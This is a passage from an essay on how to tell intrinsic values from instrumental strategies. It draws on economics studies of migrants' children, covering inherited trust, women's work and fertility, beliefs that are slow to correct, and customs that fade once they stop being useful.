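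The rule permits giving every stranger a weight of 0.2 or giving every stranger 0.8, because both are consistent. But a woman who gives people less weight the further they are from where she is will reverse her choices when she travels. In Paris she will pay to move a donation from London to Paris, and after taking the train to London she will pay to move it back. A constant discount rate prevents such reversals over time but not over distance, because she can travel back and forth between two cities but not between two years. The rule therefore excludes favouring whoever is nearby but permits favouring cousins, who remain her cousins wherever she goes.

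Another participant guessed that something is a parameter if you can be happier acting against it than following it. The participant counted time discounting as a parameter, expecting to be happier saving for early retirement than spending the money on candy bars and cinema tickets. This test fits impatience that people regret, but it assumes that people want only happiness for its own sake. A mother sitting up with a sick child might be happier if she could forget about him and go to sleep, but that doesn't make her love a parameter.

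Another suggestion in the thread was that anything young babies want is an intrinsic value, and that values that vary between cultures are probably instrumental. But babies have no sexual desire, and people in very different cultures want money, a standard example of an instrumental value. These tests also settle the main question in advance, because under them culture could almost never give anyone a new intrinsic value.

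The most promising suggestion was that a person's real values are those she would end up with if she kept questioning her intuitions and changing herself until everything was consistent, and that the values she uses from day to day only approximate these. A discount rate would then be a parameter if setting it to zero gave roughly her real values and a higher rate gave roughly the ones she uses. This answers the objection about *F*(*U*), because *p* now measures the distance between two sets of values that we can define separately.

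It also judges her by her own standards rather than by happiness or by what babies want. But different ways of reflecting might lead her to different conclusions, and some might never lead to one. If a nationalist reads moral philosophy for ten years and comes to care equally about everyone, he may have discovered what he valued all along, or the reading may have changed his values. Nobody has carried out the whole process, so we can't use it to classify past changes.

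### Migrants' children

The best practical test is whether an attitude survives after it stops being useful. Migrants provide many cases to study. A man who distrusts strangers because the courts in his country are corrupt has less reason to do so once he lives somewhere with honest courts. But he may be too old to change his habits, so economists often study migrants' children, who grew up in the new country.

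*Sticky Traditions* (Giuliano 2026), a review of research on how norms persist and change, describes the method of comparing the children of immigrants from different countries who were all born in the same country. These children live under the same laws and institutions, so if their attitudes still resemble those in their parents' countries, their parents probably passed something on. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 20% in another say that most people can be trusted, but the figures for the American-born children of migrants from those countries are 45% and 35%. The gap between the children is 10 points, a quarter of the 40-point gap between the countries.

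In 2010, Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc used this approach to study trust. According to Giuliano, they found that differences in trust between countries of origin persist among migrants' grandchildren and great-grandchildren but weaken with each generation.

In 2009 Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli studied work and fertility among married women in the 1970 US census who were born in the United States to foreign-born fathers. They compared each woman's working hours and number of children with the rates of female employment and fertility in her father's country in 1950. Those rates depended partly on local wages and laws, which did not apply to a woman living in America in 1970. If the rates still predicted her behaviour, the likely reason was the preferences and beliefs her family had brought with them. Women whose fathers came from countries where female employment was one standard deviation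 higher worked about 7.5% more hours, and those whose fathers came from countries where fertility was one standard deviation higher had about 14% more children. Both links remained after Fernández and Fogli allowed for the women's education and their husbands' characteristics.

Some attitudes last longer than others. In 2019 Francesco Giavazzi and colleagues compared generations of migrants' descendants in the United States. Views about whether other people are trustworthy, helpful and fair converged most, followed by views about women's roles and the family, and then by views about politics, sexual morality and abortion.

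This suggests that much of the inherited difference in trust consists of expectations, which people revise as they meet strangers. A person can notice that shopkeepers give her the right change, but no comparable experience would show her that her parents were wrong about abortion. But the contrast doesn't prove this, because people might also give up a value quickly if their neighbours disapproved of it.

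### What else could persist

Migrants are not a random sample of the people in their home countries. If the most trusting people leave one country and the least trusting leave another, their children may differ in trust even if the two countries have the same average level. This selection matters less if migrants from every country are unusually trusting by the same amount, because the gaps between groups stay the same. Migrants' children also inherit their parents' genes, so the method holds the country of residence constant but doesn't separate culture from biology.

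People living in the same country don't necessarily face the same rewards either. A daughter may stay at home because her relatives would be angry if she took a job, or because employers discriminate against her. Giuliano reports that how strongly attitudes persist depends on family ties in the country of origin, how easily migrants can learn English and how segregated their neighbourhoods are. This could be because values persist best in close communities, or because relatives and neighbours keep enforcing the old rules.

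Beliefs that change slowly are the most serious problem for the test. Suppose a girl learns from her parents that 25% of strangers are honest, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had dealt with 40 strangers and found 10 of them honest. In her country, 75% are honest. After 40 typical dealings of her own, she will believe that 50% are honest, and after 160, that 65% are. She may pass her remaining pessimism on to her children. If she avoids strangers altogether, she will never learn that she is wrong. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales showed in 2008 how a whole society could get stuck this way, because parents teach distrust and people trade too little to discover that others are honest.

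The same could be true of women's work. In a 2011 model by Fogli and Laura Veldkamp, women don't know whether a mother's job harms her children, and they learn by watching nearby mothers who work. When few mothers work, women have little evidence, so their beliefs change slowly. Two women could want the same things for their children and still make different choices because their mothers had taught them different beliefs.

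One way to check is to correct people's beliefs and see whether their behavior changes. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues did this in a 2020 experiment with 500 married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Most of the men privately thought that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told some of them the true figure for their group, 32% of those men signed their wives up for a job-search platform, compared with 23% of the rest. Five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. A mistaken belief about other men therefore explained part of what might have looked like a conservative value. The men who still didn't sign up may have objected to women's work in itself, but some may have had wives who didn't want a job.

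### When attitudes disappear

Attitudes that change quickly with the rewards look more like strategies. In parts of Indonesia, married couples traditionally live with the wife's parents, who can rely on their daughter's support in old age. Natalie Bau found in 2021 that when the government introduced pensions, daughters in these communities became less likely to finish secondary school or to live with their parents after marriage. She found the same pattern among sons in Ghana, where some groups expect sons to stay. Parents seem to have kept the custom, and paid for the child's education, partly to provide for their own old age.

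The Southern code of honour may also have depended on its usefulness for longer than it first seems. In 2014 Pauline Grosjean compared modern crime rates in American counties with the number of Scottish and Irish herders who had settled in each. Counties with more of these settlers had more violence only in the South, where the law was weaker and a reputation for hitting back remained useful. If the settlers' descendants had kept valuing honour for its own sake, the link should have appeared elsewhere too.

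But a norm can disappear over several generations even if everyone who held it was sincere. A man in Pennsylvania might have cared about honour all his life, yet not taught his sons to fight because he saw that fighting would only get them arrested. His sons would then have grown up without valuing honour.
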